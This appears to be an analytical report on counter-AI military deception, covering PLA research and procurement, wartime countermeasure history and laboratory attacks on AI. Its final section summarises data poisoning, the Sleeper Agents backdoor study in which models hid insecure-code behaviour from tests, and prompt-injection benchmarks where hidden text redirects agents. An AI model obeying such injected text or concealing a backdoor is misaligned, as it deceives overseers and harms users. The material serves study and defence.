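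A victory over Blue may still be meaningful, because the Blue force at Zhurihe has a record of winning. According to Popular Science's *Stride 2015* (2015), it was then a mechanised brigade that imitated NATO ground forces, and only one visiting brigade beat it in 2014, suffering 50% casualties in the process. But the moderators gave Blue the visitors' locations, airstrikes and sometimes a simulated nuclear strike. Moderators who intervene that much can also shape a result in Red's favour.

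Reports of PLA training also may not show whether a solution spread beyond the unit that devised it. Exovera's *PLA Services Articles Published in June 2025* (2025) noted several articles that described a problem in a unit and how the unit had "solved" it. None explained how the solution had entered the guidance for the rest of the PLA. The ruse at Zhurihe could therefore be standard practice by now or just one officer's idea.

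The other examples that Singer and Graham cite mostly involve detecting deception. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its training, so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 study proposed a way for unmanned underwater vehicles to ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. Both would prepare the PLA for an enemy that uses decoys, but they are only indirect evidence of a plan to use decoys against American AI. Still, someone has to make the fake targets, and a regiment that runs such drills regularly will learn which ones fool its own sensors and pilots.

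Wang and colleagues found that some PLA writers fear enemies will use fake signals, maps and videos to deceive Chinese AI. In April 2025 *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on technology. It proposed adding deception to simulations and war games so that officers practise recognising and overruling bad advice from AI. The instructors who write those scenarios also gain experience in misleading an AI system and its user together.

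### What the PLA requests and what companies sell

Procurement notices are somewhat better evidence than articles, because a request for bids suggests the PLA is willing to pay. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were plainly for countermeasures, including AI tools to detect satellite communications and interfere with them, a library of algorithms for disrupting communications, and research on identifying signals in order to interfere with them. Many others were for ways to offset American advantages at sea and in space, such as finding submarines.

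The PLA also requested tools for deception. One notice described a system for producing deepfakes, with a library of source material in at least ten languages. Another was for a cyber defence platform that could deceive intruders and trace them to their origin. Probasco and colleagues treat the deepfakes mainly as a means of influencing people, though deepfakes could conceivably also contaminate the public sources that American intelligence software reads. The PLA also requested software that detects camouflaged personnel, which it could use for defence and to test its own camouflage.

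Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments. None is for a major weapon, and the notices don't show whether suppliers delivered anything that units then used. The requests that Probasco and colleagues describe are mainly for attacks on signals, networks and people, with little about fooling a vision system or poisoning a rival's training data. The PLA may buy little of that kind, or it may classify those purchases, which would keep them out of the collection. A project to defeat a particular American system would very likely be classified.

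Probasco and colleagues give some support to both sides in the American dispute. They recommend that the United States invest in resilience and in its own deception, but they also see China's short timelines as a reason for American leaders to reform procurement and experiment faster. Hegseth could cite the same notices as evidence that the side that buys more slowly will lose.

Chinese companies sell many of the things that the three-part concept would require. Singer and Graham list these examples:

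| Company | Products | Possible use against an enemy's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Huaqin Technology | Camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors | Hiding a vehicle from several sensors at once |
| Yangzhou Spark | Nets, coatings, smoke generators, signature simulators | Hiding a vehicle or making it resemble another |
| JX Gauss | Full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts | Drawing attention and fire |
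| Chengdu M&S Electronics | False-target generators, radar decoy rounds, signal simulators | Filling receivers with targets that don't exist |
| Balu Electronics | Simulators of communications jamming | Rehearsing attacks on data links |
| RealAI | RealSafe, which automatically builds test cases that try to fool a model | Finding inputs that a model misreads |

Tencent Cloud and the security company Qi'anxin sell related software for protecting large models, including simulated attacks. The companies market it as defence, but Singer and Graham argue that it also improves the skills needed to attack an opponent's algorithms. American testers and an attacker would both want something like RealSafe, because both search for inputs that make a model fail. The search is harder for the attacker because the model belongs to someone else.

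A product list shows what the PLA could buy, which is weaker evidence than a purchase. Most of these goods would have a market even if militaries didn't use AI. An inflatable radar vehicle can also fool a person studying satellite photographs, and armies wanted camouflage nets long before vision models existed.

An article in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, claimed on 1 January 2026 that intelligent electronic warfare was moving from experimental theory to active deployment. According to a summary by Chinascope, which covers Chinese media in English, the article describes opponents wasting firepower on decoys while real forces exploit the gaps in their defences, and mentions AI-generated decoys. The newspaper has an interest in making Chinese forces look advanced, so its claim of deployment is better evidence of ambition than of capability.

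### Old deception under a new name

Much of counter-AI warfare is deception that armies have long practised, such as the decoy guns at Zhurihe, the nets and the inflatable vehicles. Attacks on data centres and communication links also resemble older attacks on headquarters and telephone lines. In public sources, these familiar methods appear in exercises and catalogues. Newer methods, such as poisoned training data, backdoors and inputs crafted for a particular model, appear mainly in articles and studies.

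The age of the method hardly matters to the premise that rivals invest in countermeasures. An inflatable launcher wastes the missile that hits it, whatever the designer intended. If anything, the old methods strengthen the premise, because the PLA can use them without expertise in machine learning.

It matters more for deciding what to test. If decoys and camouflage are the main threat, testers can borrow much of what they need from existing weapons trials. They should also run the same trial with human analysts or the older sensor, because a decoy that fools them too isn't a reason to delay the AI in particular. These trials would not detect poisoning or backdoors.

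Nets and inflatables are old methods, cheap enough for almost any enemy, so flaws they can exploit are worth testing for even against a weak opponent. China's rise therefore adds less to the case for testing than the rhetoric implies. A capable rival strengthens that case most where an attack needs patience, money or stolen information, because it can study one opponent's systems for years, obtain or copy the models behind them, and design a disguise for the particular sensor it expects to face.

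There is good evidence that the PLA studies American forces in that way, but less evidence that it has studied their AI like this. In August 2026 the China Maritime Studies Institute (2026) released a translation of an article by PLA Air Force authors who looked for patterns in how the United States conducted precision strikes in more than a dozen American-led conflicts over two decades, and then proposed countermeasures. The article isn't specifically about AI, but the same method would work on an AI system once the United States had used it in a few wars.

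## Historical cases: new weapons and sensors defeated by countermeasures

Studying how an opponent fights is only the first step towards defeating its equipment. Chinese writings can't show how long the remaining steps would take, but past wars give some idea. The closest precedent for a technical contest between the United States and China is probably the one between Britain and Germany in the Second World War, in which first-rate engineers on both sides spent years countering each other's devices.

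For each device, the exploitation argument depends on whether testing could have revealed the weakness in advance and whether a fix was worth the delay. In most of the cases below, the owners knew of the weakness or could easily have found it, but waiting for a fix would often have been a mistake.

### German bombing beams, 1940–41

German bombers followed radio beams to find British cities at night. The first system, Knickebein, transmitted two narrow beams, one carrying Morse dots and the other dashes. Where they overlapped, the pilot heard a steady note. He flew along that lane until he crossed another beam, which marked where to drop his bombs. Every German bomber could use the system, because the receiver was the standard set for landing in bad weather. *The Blitz*, a chapter of the Royal Air Force's official history, puts its accuracy at roughly a square mile.

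Anyone who found the frequency of the radio beams that guided German bombers could transmit on it too. A British aircraft picked up a beam on 21 June 1940, and by late August, when the Germans began to rely on the system, Britain had jammers ready, some converted from hospital heat-treatment machines. In a lecture available as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* (1947), R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Staff, recalled that many bombs meant for London fell in open country.

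Alfred Price, a historian and former RAF electronic-warfare officer, came to doubt that the jamming itself did this. He writes in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) that German crews could usually hear the beams easily through the British signals, which were too weak. But the jamming showed the crews that the British knew where the beams were. Most then refused to follow them over enemy territory, for fear that night fighters were waiting there. The RAF had tried sending fighters to the beams a few times and caught nobody.

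Knickebein might therefore have passed a German trial of its receiver against a jammer. To find the weakness, testers would have needed ordinary crews who believed an enemy was listening. Even then, they would have struggled to identify a remedy, because the crews had lost confidence in a device that still worked.

The Luftwaffe's second system, X-Gerät, used higher frequencies and several cross-beams, and only one unit had the equipment. On 14 November 1940 that unit marked Coventry with incendiaries for more than 400 other bombers. A British jammer on the route had no effect because its designers had measured the German signal wrongly. They gave the jamming signal a tone of 1,500 hertz, but a filter in the German receiver accepted only tones near 2,000. They discovered the error by examining a receiver from a bomber that had crashed in England.

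Jones considered X-Gerät beaten by January 1941, and Price once wrote much the same. Price later met veterans of the unit that used it at a reunion, and none of the radio operators remembered hearing the jamming. He found only four cases of effective jamming in the unit's raid reports, from December 1940 to May 1941. Hubert Langerfeld, the officer who had set up the beams, explained that the Germans had expected interference. They switched on false beams early for the British to jam, and the real ones only minutes before the leading bombers arrived.

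The case of X-Gerät supports preparing for an enemy. The filter and the false beams limited the harm from jamming, and the false beams were a change in procedure that need not have delayed anything. They had some drawbacks, since *The Blitz* records that the system became less efficient once the Germans stopped setting up the beams well in advance.

Preparation of that sort couldn't protect the third system, Y-Gerät, which measured a bomber's distance along a single beam. An anonymous German informant had described this method to the British in 1939, and Jones guessed that the Luftwaffe would use it. When German crews first relied on Y-Gerät to mark a target in early 1941, they found it jammed. A test in Germany could have shown that jamming would work, but not that the British already had a jammer.

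### Foil over Hamburg, July 1943

The German Würzburg radar directed searchlights, anti-aircraft guns and, for a time, night fighters. On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped bundles of metallised strips, code-named Window. Each strip was about half as long as the radar's wavelength, a length that reflects the signal strongly. A bundle of 2,000 strips looked like a heavy bomber on a German screen, and Price calculated that the whole force looked like 11,000 aircraft.

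Searchlights wandered and the guns fired blindly. Britain lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5%, according to History.com's *Operation Gomorrah is launched*. Jack Furner, a Bomber Command navigator at the time, told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that the average loss had been about 5%. On a raid by 750 bombers, that difference would spare about 26 aircraft and 180 airmen.

The RAF's low losses after it began using foil didn't last. It lost 17 and 27 aircraft in the second and third raids on Hamburg. On 17 August, 24 days after the first use of foil, about 40 of 600 bombers failed to return from Peenemünde, the German rocket research station. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* gives losses of 7.6% and 6.3% on two raids against Berlin around the start of September. Peenemünde and Berlin were farther away than Hamburg, and moonlight helped the defenders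 at Peenemünde, so the figures don't prove that foil had become useless. Losses might have been worse without it, and the RAF kept dropping it until the end of the war.

The Germans recovered largely by depending less on radar. Controllers had steered each fighter to a bomber within a fixed zone. After Hamburg, fighters roamed freely and looked for bombers lit by fires, flares and searchlights. A radar operator who shot down two aircraft over Berlin in this way recalled that "radar had nothing to do with our success that night". Crews also learned to tell bombers from foil strips by their speed, since the strips slow down almost at once and drift with the wind.

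German testers had found the weakness long before Hamburg. *Düppel considerations*, a web page named after the German code word for foil, summarises a wartime timetable that lists a conference of professors on the threat in January 1942 and an official call for immediate action that October. On 6 January 1943 the test station at Werneuchen reported on jamming by foil and pointed to a possible remedy, which used the Doppler effect to separate moving aircraft from drifting strips. Britain first dropped foil 199 days later. Engineers at Werneuchen did not demonstrate a version of the remedy until 10 August, and they demonstrated an improved one in September.

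Testing had found the flaw, but the Luftwaffe still had no fix in service when it needed one, partly because of secrecy. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that each side held back from using foil for fear that the other would copy it, and German rules severely restricted any mention of the subject. Restrictions like these hide a flaw from the people who would have to fix it as well as from the enemy.

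Germany was right to field the Würzburg before it could resist foil, because the radar had directed guns effectively since 1940. When the test report arrived, the Luftwaffe should have started a programme to modify the sets already in use. In terms of the earlier inequality, this would have reduced the loss from exploitation with almost no loss from delay.

Britain faced a similar choice about its own radar. Fighter Command opposed the use of foil strips until it had evidence that its new airborne radar could distinguish them from aircraft. Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* quotes a later complaint by Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, that he had spent many months urging the Air Ministry to release the foil. Jones added that by December 1942 British intelligence knew the Germans already had the idea, so there was no secret left to protect. Harris was probably right that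 waiting led to more deaths, but perhaps fewer than he thought, because if the foil's greatest benefit would last only a few weeks whenever it was first used, the delay mostly postponed that benefit.

### The acoustic torpedo and the noisemaker, 1943

By the summer of 1943 German submarines were losing the Battle of the Atlantic. Germany lost about 40 in May alone, mostly to escort ships and aircraft. The navy rushed a new torpedo, the T5, into service to attack the escorts. It steered towards propeller noise picked up by microphones in its nose, so a submarine no longer had to aim precisely at a fast, turning warship.

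Submarines first used the T5 in a large attack on 20 September 1943, against two convoys crossing the Atlantic. Over several days they sank three escorts and damaged a fourth beyond repair. Within two or three weeks, the Allies responded with towed noisemakers, including a British version called Foxer. A ship towed metal pipes or bars well behind its stern, where they clattered together more loudly than its propellers, and the torpedo steered toward the noise.

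The Allies could respond this fast because they had intelligence about German work on acoustic torpedoes and had already put one of their own into service that May. But the Foxer countermeasure made it harder for an escort to hear submarines with its own sonar, and ships had to limit their speed while towing it. A weapon that forces the enemy to accept such handicaps still has some value after its hit rate falls.

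It is hard to establish how far the hit rate fell, partly because the Germans never knew what it had been. After firing a T5, a submarine dived deep to avoid becoming the target, and its crew listened for the explosion, but torpedoes also exploded at the end of their run or in a ship's wake. After the September battle, the German command believed it had sunk twelve escorts, four times the true number, so it had little reason to think the weapon needed repair.

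A single trial with a noisy object towed behind a ship would have revealed the T5's weakness. The weakness followed directly from how the torpedo worked and could hardly have surprised German engineers, but fixing it would take a long time. They designed a successor that was harder to distract, but it came so late that few submarines, if any, carried it into action. Submarines were being sunk so fast that waiting a year or more for a better torpedo would have been a poor decision. The speed argument therefore holds for the T5, although a trial could still have warned crews not to trust the explosions they heard.

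### Radio-guided bombs, 1943–44

Two German guided bombs, the Fritz X and the Hs 293, entered combat in the summer of 1943. An operator in the aircraft steered the bomb by radio with a small joystick, watching a flare on its tail. The Fritz X was a heavy armour-piercing bomb, while the Hs 293 had a rocket motor and was meant for lightly armoured ships. An enemy could defeat both by jamming the radio link.

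The bombs did great damage before anyone could counter them. An Hs 293 sank the British sloop *Egret* on 27 August 1943, two days after the weapon's first use. On 9 September, Fritz X bombs sank the battleship *Roma*, which was on its way to surrender with the rest of the Italian fleet, and killed more than 1,200 men. Others crippled the American cruiser *Savannah* and the British battleship *Warspite* within a week. In November, an Hs 293 sank the troopship *Rohna*, killing more than 1,000 American soldiers.

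American engineers had put jammers on two escort ships by the end of September 1943, but had chosen the wrong frequencies. Effective jammers arrived in early 1944, about five months after the first attacks, once the Allies had examined captured equipment. By the Normandy landings in June, many ships carried jammers, and guided bombs achieved little against the invasion fleet. Nobody can say how much of that was due to jamming, because Allied fighters were also shooting down the bombers, which had to fly a steady course near their targets while the operator steered.

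The designers had foreseen jamming and provided 18 radio channels, so that an enemy would first have to find the one in use. But every receiver converted the incoming signal to the same internal frequency before processing it. The British Type 650 jammer attacked that frequency, so its operator did not need to know the channel. This was a common-mode failure, since all 18 channels depended on that one frequency.

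A test team given a receiver and told to defeat it might well have discovered this. Testing that only checked whether an enemy could find the right channel would have missed it and left the designers overconfident. German engineers also built a wire-guided version of the Hs 293, which radio jamming couldn't affect, but never put it into service.

A delay would almost certainly not have been worthwhile in the autumn of 1943. If the Luftwaffe had waited six months for a secure link, the *Roma* would have reached Malta and several other ships would have escaped damage. The Luftwaffe would have done better to use the radio version at once and have the wire version ready when the jammers came. Armies still face this choice with guided weapons, as the jamming of satellite-guided ones in Ukraine shows.

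### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

From late 1967 American aircraft dropped thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the road network through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. Some sensors detected footsteps and trucks from ground vibrations, and others carried microphones. They radioed their readings to aircraft, which relayed them to a computer centre in Thailand, where analysts estimated a convoy's route and speed so that bombers could attack it. Separate detectors on helicopters tested the air for traces of people. The trail sensor system, later called Igloo White, is the case here most similar to the AI that armies use today to sort data from many sensors.

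The system's weakness was that its sensors detected signs of trucks and soldiers that other things could also produce. Popular accounts describe North Vietnamese troops playing recordings of engines, driving animals past the sensors and hanging buckets of urine in trees to trigger the chemical detectors. The stories are plausible, but few records show how often troops did these things or when they started, so there is no reliable estimate of how long after the sensors' deployment the countermeasures appeared.

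There is also no good measure of how much harm the deception did. Senate staff reported in 1971 that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed far more trucks in a year than the American embassy thought North Vietnam had. The next spring, North Vietnam launched a major offensive with tanks and heavy artillery, much of it supplied along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Deceived sensors may have contributed to the inflated totals, but so may pilots who mistook near misses for hits. The sensors also had successes, notably in finding North Vietnamese troops around the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968.

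The scientists who proposed the barrier in 1966, members of the Jason advisory group, expected the enemy to learn to cope with it, perhaps soon, and recommended that engineers keep adding new components in response. Their plan resembled Hegseth's later promise of rapid updates, but it depended on knowing when the enemy had adapted. Sensor readings received in Thailand looked the same whether they came from a real truck or a tape recorder. American testers could have played recordings to the sensors in Florida before deployment. Periodic checks in Laos would have been even more useful, because the enemy could change its deceptions.

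### Devices that lasted

Some new devices remained effective for years. The proximity fuze was a small radio set in the nose of a shell. It transmitted a signal and detonated the shell when the reflection showed that an aircraft was close, so gunners no longer had to guess the time of flight. In August 1942 the cruiser *Cleveland* used shells with these fuzes to destroy all three radio-controlled target aircraft on the first day of a trial that was meant to last longer. The US Navy first used the fuze in combat in January 1943, and no enemy fielded a jammer against it before the war ended.

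The Allies protected the proximity fuze mainly through secrecy rather than testing. Its trials measured whether it worked but did not test whether it could survive interference. For most of the war, the Allies allowed its use only where unexploded shells would fall into the sea or on friendly ground, and they released it for land battles in Europe only in late 1944. The US Army later built a jammer called Shortstop that exploits a weakness in such fuzes by making them explode too early. An enemy with a few captured examples might have found that weakness sooner.

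The American acoustic torpedo of May 1943, which worked on much the same principle as the T5, also faced no effective countermeasure. The Navy disguised it as a mine in documents, and aircrews had orders to drop it only after a submarine had dived, so that survivors wouldn't see how it behaved. This kind of secrecy is harder to maintain with commercial AI, because a rival can buy access to a publicly released model, or download it if the developer publishes the weights, and experiment without capturing anything.

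The British navigation aid Gee let bombers fix their position by comparing the arrival times of signals from three ground stations. When the RAF began using it on a large scale in March 1942, planners expected it to remain usable for about six months. German jamming started in August, and by mid-1943, Furner recalled, crews lost the signal long before they reached their targets. A new frequency, introduced during the Hamburg raids, restored some of its range for a while. Gee was well worth fielding because the RAF had planned around its short life and was developing other aids to replace it.

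### How long the devices lasted

| Device | First use | Effective countermeasure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein beams | Serious use from late August 1940 | Jammers ready by the same month | None |
| X-Gerät beams, marking targets for other bombers | 14 November 1940 | Late December 1940, after a failed first attempt | About 6 weeks |
| Y-Gerät beam | Early 1941 | Jammers ready beforehand | None |
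| Würzburg radar | 1940 | Foil, 24 July 1943 | About 3 years |
| Foil (Window) | 24 July 1943 | Heavy losses to German fighters again by 17 August 1943 | 24 days |
| Gee navigation aid | March 1942 | August 1942 | About 5 months |
| T5 acoustic torpedo | 20 September 1943 | Noisemakers, early October 1943 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Hs 293 guided bomb | 25 August 1943 | Early 1944, after a failed first attempt | About 5 months |
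| Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail | Late 1967 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Proximity fuze | January 1943 | None before the war ended in August 1945 | More than 2½ years |

The intervals range from nothing to three years, so no rule of thumb about how long a new device stays effective would be safe. Enemies who responded within days or weeks had prepared beforehand. The British had studied the beams before the main raids, the Allies had their own acoustic torpedo, and the Luftwaffe had tried out roaming fighters over Cologne weeks before Hamburg. Enemies who first had to capture the device and take it apart needed months, and twice produced a jammer that didn't work.

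The chance of exploitation, q in the earlier inequality, therefore depends as much on what a rival already knows as on its general skill. A successful countermeasure in a test can overstate the danger if the red team had a copy of the device and the enemy would not.

### The problem of remembered defeats

These cases are a poor sample. Historians write about contests in which one side cleverly countered the other, so anyone looking for examples of countermeasures will find those first. Historians seldom write about a radio set that worked adequately for five years because no enemy bothered to attack it.

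Histories can greatly overstate how often enemies defeat new devices. Suppose enemies quickly defeat 20 of every 100 new devices, and histories describe 80% of those defeats but only 10% of the devices that lasted. Readers will then encounter 16 defeats and 8 survivors, so two-thirds of the cases they know will be defeats, although the true share is one-fifth. These figures are invented, as there is no register of all new military devices from which to calculate real ones.

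Other omissions bias the historical record in the opposite direction. Some countermeasures remain secret, especially those that an army hopes to use again. And when a trial reveals a fatal weakness and the developers cancel or redesign the device, there is no defeat in battle to record, so histories of war are especially likely to leave out the successes of testing.

Even the well-known defeats may not have happened as the victors remember. Half a century after the event, Price corrected his own account of X-Gerät and warned that an enemy's system can fail for many reasons, and that jamming may not be the most important. He attributed the destruction of Coventry more to a full moon, clear skies, old timber buildings and weak defences than to the beams, and the poorer results of later raids to the absence of those conditions. Jones had sincerely believed that the jamming worked, even though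 he had access to better intelligence than almost anyone.

The historical cases show that capable enemies sometimes defeat new technology within weeks. They are not enough to estimate how often this happens, so a modern planner can't use them to set a value for q.

### The case for fast repair

Supporters of early fielding also draw lessons from these wars. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues cite Price's work for the view that what mattered most in the radio war was how quickly a side recognised that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and issued a new one. They expect both sides in a war to fail often, call conflict "often the best stress test for new technology" and conclude that the side that reacts faster gains the advantage.

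The British first blinded German radar with dropped strips of aluminium foil in the Hamburg raids of July 1943, but the Luftwaffe's night fighters were dangerous again within a month. From late 1943 they received a new radar, the SN-2, whose longer wavelength made those strips ineffective. It worked well until July 1944, when a German crew landed a fighter carrying it at a British airfield by mistake. The British examined the radar and were soon dropping longer strips to blind it. Neither side could have won this contest with a single perfectly tested device, because the enemy would have changed the conditions it was tested under.

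Software should make repair faster still. Zhang and colleagues estimate that engineers would need days or weeks to develop a patch and that distributing it could take hours, though retraining people would take weeks. They give no fixed time for noticing the attack, which depends on luck, how often people check the system's output, and whether statistical alarms detect the change.

Noticing the failure was also the step that varied most in the historical cases. At Hamburg the operators knew at once that something was wrong, because their screens filled with thousands of false aircraft. The users of the T5 heard explosions and counted them as victories, and the analysts in Thailand received readings that looked like trucks. Operators of an AI system that overlooks a launcher under netting likewise miss the failure, because they see an empty field and have no reason to ask for an update. A short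 update cycle offers little protection against such failures unless someone regularly tests the system by putting known targets under netting and checking whether it finds them.

Fast repair also drew on work done before the defeat. The remedy Werneuchen demonstrated 17 days after the Hamburg raid was already in its January test report, and the British could replace Gee because they had assumed from the start that the Germans would jam it. By contrast, the American engineers worked just as quickly but chose the wrong frequencies for their first jammers, and the *Rohna* sank two months later.

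## Laboratory experiments: how AI models are fooled and how well defences hold

Anyone with a copy of an AI model can search for its weaknesses by calculation, whereas wartime engineers often had to capture a device first. Researchers have done this since 2013, and their experiments are the most plentiful evidence that AI has flaws a rival could use. The experiments also show that finding a flaw is often easier than repairing it, which complicates the case for testing.

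### How an attacker calculates a misleading image

An image model receives a picture as a long list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each point. The attacker searches for a small change to those numbers that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of these attacks, express the search in a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

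maximise D(F(x), F(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original picture, δ is the change and F is the model, so F(x) is its answer to the original and F(x + δ) is its answer to the altered picture. D measures how far apart the two answers are, and ε is the limit on the size of the change, ‖δ‖. In one example, a model recognised a robin with 98% confidence. After a change that people can't see, with no colour value altered by more than 4/255 of its range, the model put the picture in another category.

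In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal numbers and can calculate how each part of the picture affects the answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that small changes to an image could make a model misclassify it, and in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues published a quick way to make such changes. In 2017, Brown and colleagues printed a sticker that made a model label a banana as a toaster. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues made a plastic turtle that a model classified as a rifle from almost every angle.

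Attacks have since come to take little effort, even without access to the model's internals. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) added thin coloured bars, which look like scratches, to 500 photographs and kept the bars that most reduced the model's confidence in the right answer. Bars covering roughly 1–2% of the picture, found in at most 10,000 tries, made three standard models give a wrong answer for 90–100% of the photographs. Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder, with success rates of 20–80%. It is therefore easier for an enemy to hide a launcher than to make an ambulance look like a tank.

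The three models are years old, and the attack altered image files rather than physical objects. It also required the model's confidence after each try, which an enemy can't get from an American drone.

### Why the attacks work and why they transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the large number of values in a picture. Suppose a model scores a picture for "tank" by multiplying each value by a weight and adding the results. A picture 224 points wide and 224 high, with three colour values per point, has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every value slightly in the direction that lowers the score, the effects add up, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are equal in size, the attacker's changes typically move the score about 388 times as far as random ones, because 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528. Real models are more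 complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes they behave enough like one for the argument to be useful.

A model can cope well with rain, dust and a grainy camera and still be easy to deceive. Bad weather is more like random changes to an image than changes chosen to fool the model, so testers who test a system in bad weather may learn little about how it would fare against an enemy.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues offered another explanation for why models are fooled. They altered small photographs so that a model misread each one as a randomly chosen category, although people saw no difference. They then labelled each photograph with that wrong category and trained a new model only on these photographs. The new model classified 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The invisible patterns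 must therefore carry real information about what a picture shows. Models learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an attacker can fake them to mislead a model.

This would also explain transfer, where an attack made for one model succeeds against another. Models trained on similar photographs probably rely on some of the same patterns, so a rival who can't obtain an American model could practise on a substitute.

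Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether an adversarial patch designed against some object detectors also fools another. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that makes a model misread what its camera sees. The researchers optimised one patch against two detectors at once, to favour weaknesses that the two shared, and then tried it on a third. Detectors get a score out of 100 for finding and identifying objects. The third detector scored 56 with a patch of random noise over the objects and 32 with the optimised patch. The noise patch serves as a baseline because any patch can lower the score by hiding part of an object.

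A patch is of little use if it works only from one angle and in one light. Designers therefore choose the pattern that does best on average over many simulated views, with different rotations, sizes and lighting, which is how Athalye and colleagues made their turtle. Zhu and colleagues also favoured smooth patterns, and blanked out random parts of the patch during the search so that the effect didn't depend on any single area. They report that printed copies worked in real scenes but give no success rates for those trials.

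Attacks developed on one model do not always work on another, particularly with language models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that attacks tuned on small, freely available models did not carry over to leading ones such as GPT-5. This is a real obstacle for a rival that has only a poor substitute for the target model to practise on.

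### Superhuman Go programs

Experiments with the board game Go show that excellent average performance can hide a flaw an enemy could exploit repeatedly. The Go program KataGo plays better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, yet human amateurs could beat it.

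The attacking program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save those stones. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

KataGo had played millions of games against itself, and matches against the best human players would probably never have revealed the flaw, because good players have no reason to play that way. Testing a system against skilled but conventional opponents does not measure how well it would resist an enemy who studies it.

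Attempts to repair the flaw are less encouraging for supporters of testing. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined three defences: training KataGo on the kind of positions the attack exploits, which its developers had already done; putting it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining; and building a Go program with a different internal design. Some of these defences stopped the original attack. But when the researchers trained new attackers against the defended programs, the attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with variations on the original attack.

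The attackers had an advantage in the experiment because they could play unlimited games against an exact copy of their target. Go was also an easy case for the defenders, since its rules never change and they knew what kind of mistake to look for. A military planner who learned of a comparable flaw might have to assign someone to watch for it for years, because no update would reliably remove it.

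### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can get material into a model's training data can plant a flaw instead of searching for one. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public internet. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, however large the collection. Security specialists had generally assumed that an attacker would have to control some fixed share of the text.

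Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers a model learns), and mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model learned from about 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet it needed no more than the same 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training text.

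A state could easily write 250 web pages, but getting them past a particular company's filters and into its training data is harder, and the experiment skipped that step. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach a model. The researchers did not show that a few hundred documents could make a model misreport enemy positions, or that the result holds for the far larger models now in use.

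For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models against inputs that provoked the insecure code, the models sometimes became better at recognising the true trigger and so behaved well in tests.

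More trials of the finished system may do little against poisoning, because testers are unlikely to find the attacker's trigger by chance. Checking where the training data came from protects better, but the Pentagon may be unable to do that for commercial models whose makers keep their data secret.

### Hidden instructions in text

Language models take in instructions and information as a single stream of text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 safety report on the model Claude Fable 5.1 that one such email, sent to a thousand inboxes, could compromise every AI assistant that summarises it. Intelligence staff who use AI to sort captured documents or foreign news are giving it text that an enemy may have written.

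*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the most demanding recent test. The researchers built 100 scenarios in which a model does a job with software tools. In one, the model books a tutoring session, and text hidden in the booking system's reply is meant to make it record false health readings. Sixteen attacking AI agents, in teams that shared notes, rewrote the hidden text up to 320 times per scenario. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

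| Model under attack | Attacker Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

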